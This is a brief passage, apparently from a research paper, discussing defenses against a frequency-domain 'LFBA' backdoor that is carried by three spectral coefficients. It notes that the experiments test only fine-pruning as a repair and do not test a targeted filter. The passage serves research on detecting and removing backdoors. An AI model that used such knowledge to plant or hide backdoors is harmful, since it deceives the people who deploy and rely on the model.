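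If the defender could identify the three coefficients, removing only those would leave more than 99% of the spectrum intact. The experiments do not include such a filter, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The only model repair they include is fine-pruning, so it is also unknown whether another repair could remove the LFBA backdoor with little loss of accuracy.
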